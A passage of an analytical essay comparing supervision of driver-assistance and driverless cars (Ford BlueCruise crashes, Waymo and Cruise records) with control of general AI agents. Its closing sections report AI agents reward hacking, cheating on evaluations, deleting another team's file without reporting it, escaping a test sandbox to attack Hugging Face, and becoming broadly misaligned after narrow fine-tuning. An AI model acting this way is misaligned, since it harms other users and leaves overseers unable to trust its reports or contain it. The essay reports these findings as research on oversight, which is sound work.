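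The NTSB determined that the probable cause of both crashes was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction and overreliance on the automation, with alcohol as a further cause in Philadelphia. It listed as contributing factors the car's inability to detect the Honda in San Antonio, and the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limit function properly with BlueCruise in Philadelphia.

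#### Why the cars did not brake

Ford had designed its cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 miles an hour. At long range, sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and Ford did not want its cars to brake suddenly for no reason. But hands-free mode worked at up to 80 miles an hour, and the owner's manual did not mention the 65-mile-an-hour cutoff.

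Emergency braking is a separate function, and it was switched on in both cars. But Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect emergency braking of this kind to recognize a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. In Philadelphia, the sensors first registered the Hyundai as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with the lowest possible confidence. The driver was therefore almost the only protection against a stopped car at night at more than 65 miles an hour. This weakness was known, and Ford relied on the driver to compensate for it.

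Drivers could also switch off emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise. Neither of the drivers who crashed had done this, so the option did not cause either crash, but the NTSB wants Ford to remove it.

#### Why the cameras did not help

The camera system warned a driver who looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. Looking ahead for 0.2 seconds was normally enough to restart the count. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat indefinitely, watching the road 4% of the time without getting a warning. At 75 miles an hour, a car covers about 160 meters in 4.8 seconds. The San Antonio driver's brief glances were enough for the system to rate him attentive throughout the last five seconds.

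Euro NCAP, a European car-testing program, uses a stricter test. To earn its top ratings, a car must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so a system built to that standard should have given him another warning.

In Philadelphia, the camera system recorded that the driver was looking at the windshield. NTSB investigators put a volunteer in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The system again recorded that he was looking at the windshield. A camera on the steering column can track a driver's eyes but can't detect what is in front of them.

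#### What a lower speed would have changed

The NTSB found that if the Ford in Philadelphia had been traveling at 45 miles an hour instead of 72, its safety systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash. It based this finding on the same model's performance in tests, which only covered speeds up to about 50 miles an hour.

Slowing down would also have given the driver more time. The road's shape allowed her to see the Hyundai from at least 524 feet, or about 160 meters, away. The latest moment at which she could start braking and still stop is the time budget minus *v*/(2*a*), as in any takeover. With braking at 5 meters per second squared, this gives

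at 72 mph: 4.96 − 3.22 ≈ 1.7 seconds;
at 45 mph: 7.94 − 2.01 ≈ 5.9 seconds.

Another car just ahead of the Ford swerved around the Hyundai and may have blocked the driver's view for part of that time, so both figures could be too high. A drunk driver looking at a phone might not have used the extra four seconds, but they would have given an attentive driver a comfortable margin instead of almost none.

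Ford had a function that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the cruise control. BlueCruise did not require drivers to use it, and the Philadelphia driver's speed shows that it was off. Even with it on, she could have set it to allow 20 miles an hour above the limit, which would have let her drive at 65 in the work zone. Ford restricted where hands-free mode could operate, but its speed restriction was too loose to help.

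### Would less autonomy have prevented the crashes?

The last three columns of the table cover what would have interrupted the chain of events. Most of the entries are inferences from the evidence, not NTSB findings.

| Crash | What failed | Tighter operating domain | Less autonomy | Better supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Williston, 2016** (Tesla) | Neither car nor driver responded to a crossing truck | Yes, by excluding roads with cross traffic | Probably, since a driver who had to steer would have watched the road more | Probably |
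| **Mountain View, 2018** (Tesla) | The car steered toward a barrier while the driver was probably playing a game | Only by excluding that interchange | Yes, because a warning system could not have steered the car | Probably |
| **Tempe, 2018** (Uber) | The software did not predict the woman's path and held back its braking, and the operator was looking at her phone | Unlikely, unless the route had no pedestrians | Probably, but more automatic braking might also have worked | Probably, according to the NTSB |
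| **San Antonio, 2024** (Ford) | Neither car nor driver responded to a stationary car | Not by road type, but perhaps with a lower top speed | Probably, since a driver who had to steer could not have looked away for so long | Probably |
| **Philadelphia, 2024** (Ford) | The same, with a drunk driver who was speeding | Perhaps, if the car had kept to 45 miles an hour | Uncertain, because she might have crashed while steering too | Uncertain, because a warning can't make a driver sober |

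The Williston crash can be cited as evidence that too wide an operating domain is to blame. The Ford crashes test that explanation because Ford had adopted the remedy that the NTSB proposed after Williston. Keeping the cars on highways with ramps protected them from crossing trucks but not from cars that had stopped in their lane. That hazard was not new, since a Tesla on Autopilot had hit a parked fire truck on a California highway in January 2018. The driver had kept his hands off the wheel for most of the nearly 14-minute trip, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Autopilot Design, Plus Driver Error, to Blame for 2018 Crash* (2019).

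The Tempe crash is even harder to reconcile with this view, because the route was short, mapped and slow, and Uber's cars had driven it tens of thousands of times. Ford knew that its sensors were poor at recognizing stationary vehicles at high speed, and Uber knew that its software would not brake hard in some emergencies. Both companies relied on a person to handle these situations. Drexler could fairly reply that his argument assumes proper testing and that Uber's software was still in development, but finding a weakness in testing does little good if the company then relies on a supervisor who isn't watching.

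The view that autonomy is to blame fits more of the cases. In all five, the automation was doing the routine work, and the person had stopped supervising it properly. An attentive person could probably have acted soon enough in San Antonio and Tempe, so time was not the main problem in those cases. Control failed there at the first step, noticing, and the automation had allowed people to drive for minutes at a time without noticing anything.

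Removing autonomy would not have helped in every respect, though. The software steered the car into danger only at Mountain View. In the other four crashes it carried on when it should have braked, and better automatic braking could have prevented the impact or made it less severe. From September 2029, American rules will require most new cars to be able to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 miles an hour, by day or night, and at least to start braking by themselves at speeds up to about 90. The NTSB calculates that a car traveling at 74 miles an hour, roughly the speed in San Antonio, would hit the obstacle at about 39 if it started braking at the point where a car doing 62 could just stop. According to a study it cites, that reduction in speed would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision from about 76% to less than 1%.

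People also drive drunk and distracted without any automation. In 2023, crashes involving a drunk driver killed 12,429 people in the United States. BlueCruise may have made it easier for the Philadelphia driver to use her phone, but she might still have crashed without the system.

### Crashes that investigators do not see

These investigations show how supervision fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails. According to Consumer Reports, the NTSB investigates only a limited number of highway crashes each year and has taken a special interest in driver-assistance technology. Crashes with automation are therefore more likely to get a detailed report than similar crashes without it.

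The larger problem is that a crash happens only after every safeguard has failed, so crash files alone cannot show how often driver supervision works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars fail to react to 1,000 stationary vehicles and the drivers brake in time for 998 of them. Investigators examine the two crashes and find an inattentive driver in both, although supervision failed in only 0.2% of cases. If the drivers had braked in time for only 500, and investigators had examined two of the 500 crashes, their files would look the same. The Mountain View driver's earlier corrections were also cases where supervision worked, and they are known only because he later died at the same place.

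Crashes that automation prevents are also missing. If a car brakes for a stopped truck while its driver is reading a message, there is nothing to investigate. Good evidence shows that collision warnings and emergency braking prevent crashes. The NTSB, citing Cicchino's study, considers it uncertain whether automatic steering adds any further benefit.

The United States has no complete count of crashes involving Level 2 systems. Since July 2021, carmakers have had to report serious crashes in which such a system was in use shortly beforehand. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 and Ford 35. These figures are little help in judging which system is safer, because Tesla's cars usually notify the company of a crash automatically and Ford's do not. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month,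 when the NTSB called to ask about it.

The reports also leave out mileage. After Williston, the NTSB asked the regulator to make carmakers report how many miles their cars drive with automation switched on. In March 2026 the NTSB closed that request, classing the response as unacceptable. Under the recommendations that replaced it, new cars would record more data and notify their makers of crashes, but carmakers would not have to report mileage.

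## Are cars without a human driver harder to control?

Waymo publishes how far its cars drive themselves, which makers of Level 2 cars do not have to report. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They do the same job as a human taxi driver, so their record comes close to testing what happens when a company removes the person and keeps the task. If autonomy makes cars harder to control, more of the software's mistakes should end in harm, because nobody in the car can correct them.

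### How often do driverless cars crash?

Waymo counts its crashes using the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator. It compares this count with the number of crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome, through June 2026 | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
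|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Any reported injury** | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| **Airbag deployed in any vehicle** | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| **Serious injury or death** | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes, and the intervals from those counts. The intervals account only for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes, not for error in the human benchmark.

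Waymo builds that benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways, then adjusts for the parts of each city that its cars use most. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a taxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.8. A fleet with 3 crashes per million miles would look slightly worse than human drivers before the adjustment and much better after it.

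Waymo also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers, because roughly 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so it probably slightly understates its advantage there.

Waymo's own researchers did most of this work. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analyzed the first 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. They found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

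IIHS, which insurers fund, separately found the 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes mentioned earlier. Its researchers read the crash reports and judged which crashes police would normally have recorded, but they relied on Waymo for the mileage. Collision Repair Mag gives the counts as 64 crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, against 900,509 in about 222 billion human-driven miles. Allowing for chance variation in the count of 64, the reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little, since human drivers would have had only about two crashes over the 555,000 miles that Waymo drove there.

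### Are the comparisons fair?

An empty taxi has nobody inside to injure, so empty cars probably make the injury figures look somewhat better. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crashes reported by all the companies that test or run automated cars, and found that 52% of the driverless crashes involved an empty car. Crashes of automated cars injured people less often than crashes of human-driven cars, and empty cars accounted for about 42% of that gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Airbag deployments also fell, by 82%, so empty cars can't explain most of the result.

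Erratic braking, which could lead other drivers to run into driverless cars, is unlikely to be a large problem. IIHS found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than human-driven ones, as Smart Cities Dive reports. Front-to-rear collisions still account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, and they fell by only 48%. In the more severe rear-end crashes that Jang studied, another vehicle hit the automated car about eight times as often as the automated car hit the vehicle ahead. Either cautious driving or erratic braking could produce that pattern.

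The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, that accounts for the old cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models. A passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and a careful friend would need an equivalent comparison with sober drivers, but nobody has made one because nobody knows how many miles sober people drive.

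The benchmark can't adjust for time of day either, because human mileage is available only as an annual average. Waymo's cities get no appreciable snow, so the results don't cover driving in snow. These gaps affect how widely the result applies more than whether it is real.

None of this yet shows that driverless cars prevent deaths. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistical comparison. At the national rate, human driving would result in about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a large improvement would be hard to distinguish from luck. Waymo's record also includes a fatal crash in January 2025, when a speeding driver in San Francisco hit stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Counting that crash, Waymo would need the 395 million miles calculated earlier.

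### What takes the driver's place?

Low crash rates don't show that people can correct the mistakes driverless cars still make. A driver can notice an error, decide what to do and hit the brake within a few seconds. In a driverless taxi, several safeguards each do part of that work, at very different speeds.

| Safeguard | How soon it can act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **The car's own braking and safe stop** | Less than a second to begin | A Cruise car braked for a pedestrian in San Francisco |
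| **Remote assistance** | Seconds or longer, usually after the car asks | A Waymo asked whether a school bus had its signals on |
| **Limits on where or when the fleet drives** | As little as a day | Waymo tightened its weather limits after a car met a flooded road |
| **A software fix** | Days to months | Waymo took 56 days to correct its cars' behavior around school buses |
| **Suspension of a permit** | Days to weeks | California suspended Cruise's permits after 22 days |

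Only the car can act in time to prevent most collisions. A taxi at 25 miles an hour covers about 11 meters a second, so it would travel another 56 meters if a remote worker took five seconds to look at the cameras and respond. Remote assistance therefore works best when the car can stop before requesting help.

A company can restrict its cars much faster than it can repair them. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* describes how Waymo changed its maps and weather controls on the same day as the flooded-road incident. Waymo's cars had also entered closed construction zones on freeways and kept driving at speed. The company stopped using freeways, which gave its engineers time to fix the software, and returned to them on June 25, 2026.

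### The Cruise car that moved again

On the night of October 2, 2023, a car driven by a person in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

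Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact on the side of the car. After a side impact, the car was designed to pull out of traffic rather than stay where it was. One camera captured the woman's legs, but the software did not recognize that she was under the car. Exponent thought that even an attentive human driver would probably have been unable to avoid hitting her. But such a driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

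The car's fallback maneuver, pulling over, injured her further. Pulling over is often safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but choosing correctly requires knowing what the car has hit, and the car's picture of its surroundings may be wrong after a collision. A car moving at 7.7 miles an hour covers 20 feet in less than two seconds. Even allowing for the time the car took to get moving, a remote worker would have had very little chance of stopping it.

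California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the company had misrepresented safety information and that the video it first showed officials ended before the car moved again. Quinn Emanuel, however, found that employees had intended to show the whole video but had internet trouble, and that they did not mention the dragging. It blamed poor leadership and judgment more than a plan to deceive. NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. Whether or not Cruise meant to deceive officials, a regulator that depends on the company for information can't correct a fault until the company describes it properly.

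In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. The company estimated that, without a fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The 50,000 miles of testing that California now requires at each stage would almost certainly not reveal a fault that causes crashes so rarely.

### The school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a software update, released on August 20, 2025, that changed how its cars predicted what others on the road would do. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars also had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), after the update the software sometimes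 determined that a car stopped for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

Each feature made sense by itself, and the harm came from how they interacted. As with MCAS, the narrow task did not ensure that testing would catch the problem.

The recall report allows a rough test of how fast a company can correct a fault that does not cause an immediate crash:

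- **September 22, 2025:** A Waymo slows for a school bus and then proceeds too early, the first known case.
- **October:** Engineers notice that such events have become more frequent and find the cause.
- **October 30:** A safety committee decides to release a fix outside the normal schedule.
- **November 5 to 17:** Waymo installs the fix on all 3,067 affected cars.
- **December 10:** Waymo files the recall.

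The last car was repaired 56 days after the first event, and 38 of those days passed before the decision to release the fix. Most of the delay was in noticing the fault, understanding it and deciding what to do, as it often is for a driver. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions resulting from the fault.

#### How many incidents followed the fix?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said its software fix was complete. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA's filing gives the number only as "a majority" and marks the total as confidential.

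Local records give only a partial count. The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents by November 24, when NHTSA cited the district's complaint in an email to Waymo (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). By late January the district had documented 23, according to Education Week (2026). If NHTSA's count includes the 12 citations in the recall report, which all date from November 14 or earlier, a majority would mean at least 13 later incidents.

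A majority of incidents after the fix does not prove that it failed, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If 12 incidents occurred in those two months and 13 in the following eleven and a half, the monthly rate fell by about four-fifths, without adjusting for school holidays or changes in mileage. But the true number after the fix could be far higher than 13. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March, which is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. NHTSA could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the incident dates and the mileage.

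At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an event in Austin on January 12. An empty Waymo stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children, then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

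The car stopped and consulted a person before acting, as critics of autonomy want. Because the car was stationary, the remote agent had time to look, but the agent still gave the wrong answer and the car acted on it. Five human drivers also passed the same bus, so the mistake was not unique to machines. But a person at the scene might have seen the children, the lights and the stop arms more easily than someone looking at a screen more than a thousand miles away.

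The Austin district had proposed the simpler solution of keeping the cars off the road while children were traveling to and from school. Waymo declined because it believed its software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district's staff had noticed the error and decided what should happen, but they had no power to stop the cars. Waymo did, but it judged the risk differently. A smaller operating domain would have removed most of the known hazard within a day or so, which supports Drexler's side of the dispute, but this would have worked only because people already knew when and where the hazard occurred.

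### One fault, thousands of cars

Waymo's cars share their software, so one fault can affect thousands of them, whereas a human driver's mistake around a school bus is usually that driver's alone. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that the school bus fault affected 3,067 cars and the freeway fault affected all 3,871 with the same generation of the system.

Sharing also makes rare faults visible. The 12 school bus citations came within 51 days. If all 3,067 cars were in service throughout, that is one citation for about every 13,000 days of driving by a single car, or 36 years. An owner with one such car might never have learned that it had a problem, whereas Waymo's engineers saw a pattern within weeks. More generally, if each of *N* cars meets a fault at an average rate of *λ* times a day, and the company takes *D* days to repair the fleet after the first case,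 it should expect about

*NλD*

further cases before the repair is complete. Doubling the fleet halves the average wait for the first case, but doubles the number of cases during the repair. A large fleet therefore needs faster repairs to keep the same fault from doing more harm.

Level 2 cars also share software, but each has its own driver, who provides a separate, if unreliable, check. One driver's mistake does not directly affect other cars. Remote staff are less independent of one another, because many cars may need them at the same moment. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars could treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but some first sent remote staff a request for confirmation. Waymo said a surge of these requests had caused delays, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

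Repairing software is still far easier than retraining millions of people. Waymo owns its cars, so it can update them or take them off the road without asking anyone's permission. No authority can make every human driver stop for school buses within weeks. Critics of autonomy are right that a driverless fleet is harder to correct than a supervised car in the seconds before a crash, but it is easier to correct over the following weeks. Waymo's lower crash rate also suggests that, on the streets it serves, good software can more than make up for the loss of a driver who might have intervened.

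### Does the risk peak in the middle?

If risk rose steadily with autonomy, driverless taxis should be the most dangerous cars on the road. Many researchers suspect instead that the worst arrangement is in the middle, where the machine does the driving and a person must catch its mistakes. The logic is simple. If the software makes *e* dangerous errors per million miles and a person corrects a share *c* of them, the number that lead to a crash is

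*e*(1 − *c*).

Better software reduces *e*, but complacency may then reduce *c*.

| Invented example | Dangerous errors per million miles | Share a person corrects | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early software, alert supervisor** | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| **Better software, complacent supervisor** | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| **The same better software, no driver** | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| **Much better software, no driver** | 2 | 0% | 2 |

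The fleet became safer because the company improved the software before it removed the driver. The third row shows that removing the driver without changing the software made the fleet less safe, since even a complacent supervisor caught more than half of the errors. Without that row, the table would show a peak at partial automation, and removing the driver would appear to have caused the improvement. Any real peak could arise in the same way, because a carmaker can sell a Level 2 system that makes frequent errors and rely on the driver to catch them, while a driverless car with that many errors would soon lose its permit.

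The evidence is consistent with control being hardest at partial automation, but doesn't establish it. Supervised cars have crashed because their drivers were not watching, and the benefit of automatic steering remains uncertain, while Waymo's driverless cars crash far less than human drivers. But the supervised cars were mostly on freeways and the driverless ones on city streets, so their records are hard to compare. Tesla's large share of reported Level 2 crashes is also weak evidence because, as *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, it may mostly reflect the size of Tesla's fleet.

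Chen and Shladover (2024), reviewed in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, made the fairest attempt at a comparison by keeping to one city. They compared four groups in San Francisco: Uber's human drivers, automated cars with safety drivers, driverless Waymos and driverless Cruises. The supervised cars crashed about as often per mile as the Uber drivers, while driverless Waymos crashed less often and driverless Cruises more often. The two driverless fleets had the same automation level, so that level can't explain why one did better than the human drivers and the other did worse. Chen and Shladover warned that their samples were too small for firm conclusions about safety. Their supervised cars also had trained safety drivers, who may behave quite differently from ordinary owners of Level 2 cars.

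A larger study, by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), matched 2,100 crashes of supervised and more highly automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. According to Jang's summary, the automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and nearly twice as likely when turning. These results show where automation performs worse, but they don't isolate the effect of removing the driver.

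Waymo is best placed to measure that effect, because it runs much the same software with and without a person at the wheel. Of its 89 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, 64 happened in driverless operation and 25 under supervision. To compare the two fairly, researchers would need the supervised mileage for the same streets, hours and software versions. They would also need to know which crashes the safety drivers prevented, which Waymo's simulated replays of their interventions could help estimate.

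## Do the lessons from cars apply to general AI systems?

A driverless taxi only drives, whereas a general AI agent may both write software and answer a company's email. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argued in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023) that experience with self-driving cars is a good guide to general AI systems.

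She argues that a car's software guesses the next steering or braking input much as a language model guesses the next word, from patterns in its training data. Neither understands the situation as a person would, she says, so both will fail in ways that are hard to predict. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about two Tesla models braking hard for no obvious reason. In June 2022, a Cruise taxi turning left wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn too. It stopped in the middle of the intersection and the other car hit it.

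Cummings also argues that removing the driver moves human error into the code, where it can stay hidden until something goes wrong. The code also needs constant maintenance because the world changes. In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had calculated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected the correct lidar reading. Finally, she warns about effects on the wider system, such as the traffic jam that 20 Cruise cars caused when they lost contact with their remote staff.

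Some of her evidence is out of date. She wrote that self-driving cars had about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, but IIHS later found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. Her case has become stronger in another respect. In 2023 she could say that a language model might produce nonsense while a car could kill, but companies have since given language models tools and let them act.

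The evidence from cars about how people supervise machines probably applies to general AI systems better than the technical evidence does. In 1983, Bainbridge used examples from industrial plants and cockpits to describe how hard it is to watch a reliable machine, and the crews of the two 737 MAX aircraft lost control to software that used no machine learning. If people have the same difficulty with such different machines, they are likely to have it with AI agents too, whether or not those agents "guess" as cars do.

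Cummings wants regulators to set reasonable operating boundaries for AI systems and issue permits, much as California does for driverless cars, but such boundaries work only if the systems stay within them.

### One narrow goal, many ways to reach it

A general AI agent can have a task as narrow as a self-driving taxi's and still have a far wider range of possible actions. A taxi driving to the airport can choose its route and lane, but it can only steer, accelerate, brake and signal. It can't give itself a new job, acquire tools or work out how to satisfy the people who check on it. An agent whose only job is to make a program pass its tests can repair the program, but it may also be able to edit the tests or search the web for someone else's answer.

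Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system finds a way to score well without doing the job properly. NIST, the American standards agency, says this can happen when developers train models by rewarding good results, because a model can settle on an unintended solution that earns a high reward. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent whose only task was to free up space in file storage shared by several teams of programmers. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

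This behavior is common, at least in tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in a set of cybersecurity tests took banned shortcuts. When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models said it was wrong less than half the time.

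That makes errors harder to notice. When a car hits a barrier, everyone nearby knows that it has failed, but when an agent successfully cheats on a task, the result looks like finished work. A supervisor who doesn't notice the error can't correct it, even with all day to do so, and so has no control over the agent. The difference is one of degree, since cars also make errors that leave no trace, such as near misses, and Ford took weeks to learn of two fatal crashes.

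#### Can a written rule act as a boundary?

A car's software can enforce its operating domain by blocking automated driving outside it, but many limits on AI agents are only instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested how well instructions work in 1,518 runs, giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of written rules. Without a rule against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly, which means 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating.

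The strictest rules, a few sentences that listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed by cheating under those rules, and four cheated more when told not to. Cheating also shifted from searching the web toward probing the computers that ran the test. An automated taxi that can't enter one street will also find another route, but its alternatives are limited to other streets.

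A developer can make the boundary firmer by cutting off an agent's internet access. Even this failed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. They were looking for the test answers, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The following month, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents in a British safety evaluation had also taken unauthorized actions online.

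These tests were built to be difficult, and some may have rewarded cheating more than ordinary work does. Evidence from everyday use is weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. A language model sorted them and labeled 43.4% as "overeagerness" and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and the collection doesn't show how much work the agents did without trouble. US reports of Level 2 crashes similarly don't show how much driving was done without a crash.

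All this favors the argument for narrow abilities over the argument for narrow assignments. Drexler's premise was that a system can't do harm that requires abilities it lacks. That premise doesn't cover an agent with broad abilities and a narrow assignment, and the assignment alone gives little protection. Automated cars nearly always have both narrow abilities and narrow assignments, so we can't tell from their road record which of the two provides the protection.

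### Narrow training can change behavior broadly

A developer might instead try to keep a model narrow by training it on one task, but a series of experiments shows how this can go wrong. In 2025, Betley and colleagues used *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, a result the researchers called *emergent misalignment*.

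How often it did so depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that the original researchers picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions that they had chosen in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, and it is still high for behavior that appeared nowhere in the training examples.

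Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect in models trained on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When they asked the model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Subtly wrong advice is harder for a developer to spot in the training data than absurd advice, and it had a slightly stronger effect.

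Models that Wang and colleagues trained on correct advice in the same fields did not become misaligned. Training on a narrow task therefore caused the problem only when the examples were also bad.

#### Why does it spread?

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern that they named the "toxic persona". Adding this pattern to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. They infer that the bad examples strengthened a kind of character the model had already learned from its original training text.

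*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the more similar a test question was to the fine-tuning examples, the more harmful the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning. Similarity was measured by comparing the activity that the question and the examples produced in the model *before* fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between a question's distance from the examples and the harmfulness of the answer was −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ranking. Models that were only told to act as an evil character showed no such trend, and the paper rejects the idea that fine-tuning makes a model switch to one.

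The form of the examples also mattered, since content written as code caused, on average, only about half as much misalignment as the same content written as advice. If Li and colleagues are right, the damage spreads widely but fades with distance, so a developer could predict where to look first. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven.

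#### How general is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, to separate emergent misalignment from the slight damage that any fine-tuning can do. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models did so consistently. Both were large, with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

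The misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven cases where an open model became misaligned, stopping training early would have prevented this while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Harmless training data can also help. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to reverse the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary conversation, and only one of six models became significantly misaligned.

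A remedy that works in tests may not work everywhere. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which three remedies reduced misalignment but left some that appeared only in response to a particular kind of prompt. A developer who never tried such a prompt would think the problem was gone.

Inspecting the training data may not be enough either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a model trained on insecure code generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, although a person reading its training data would have seen only numbers.

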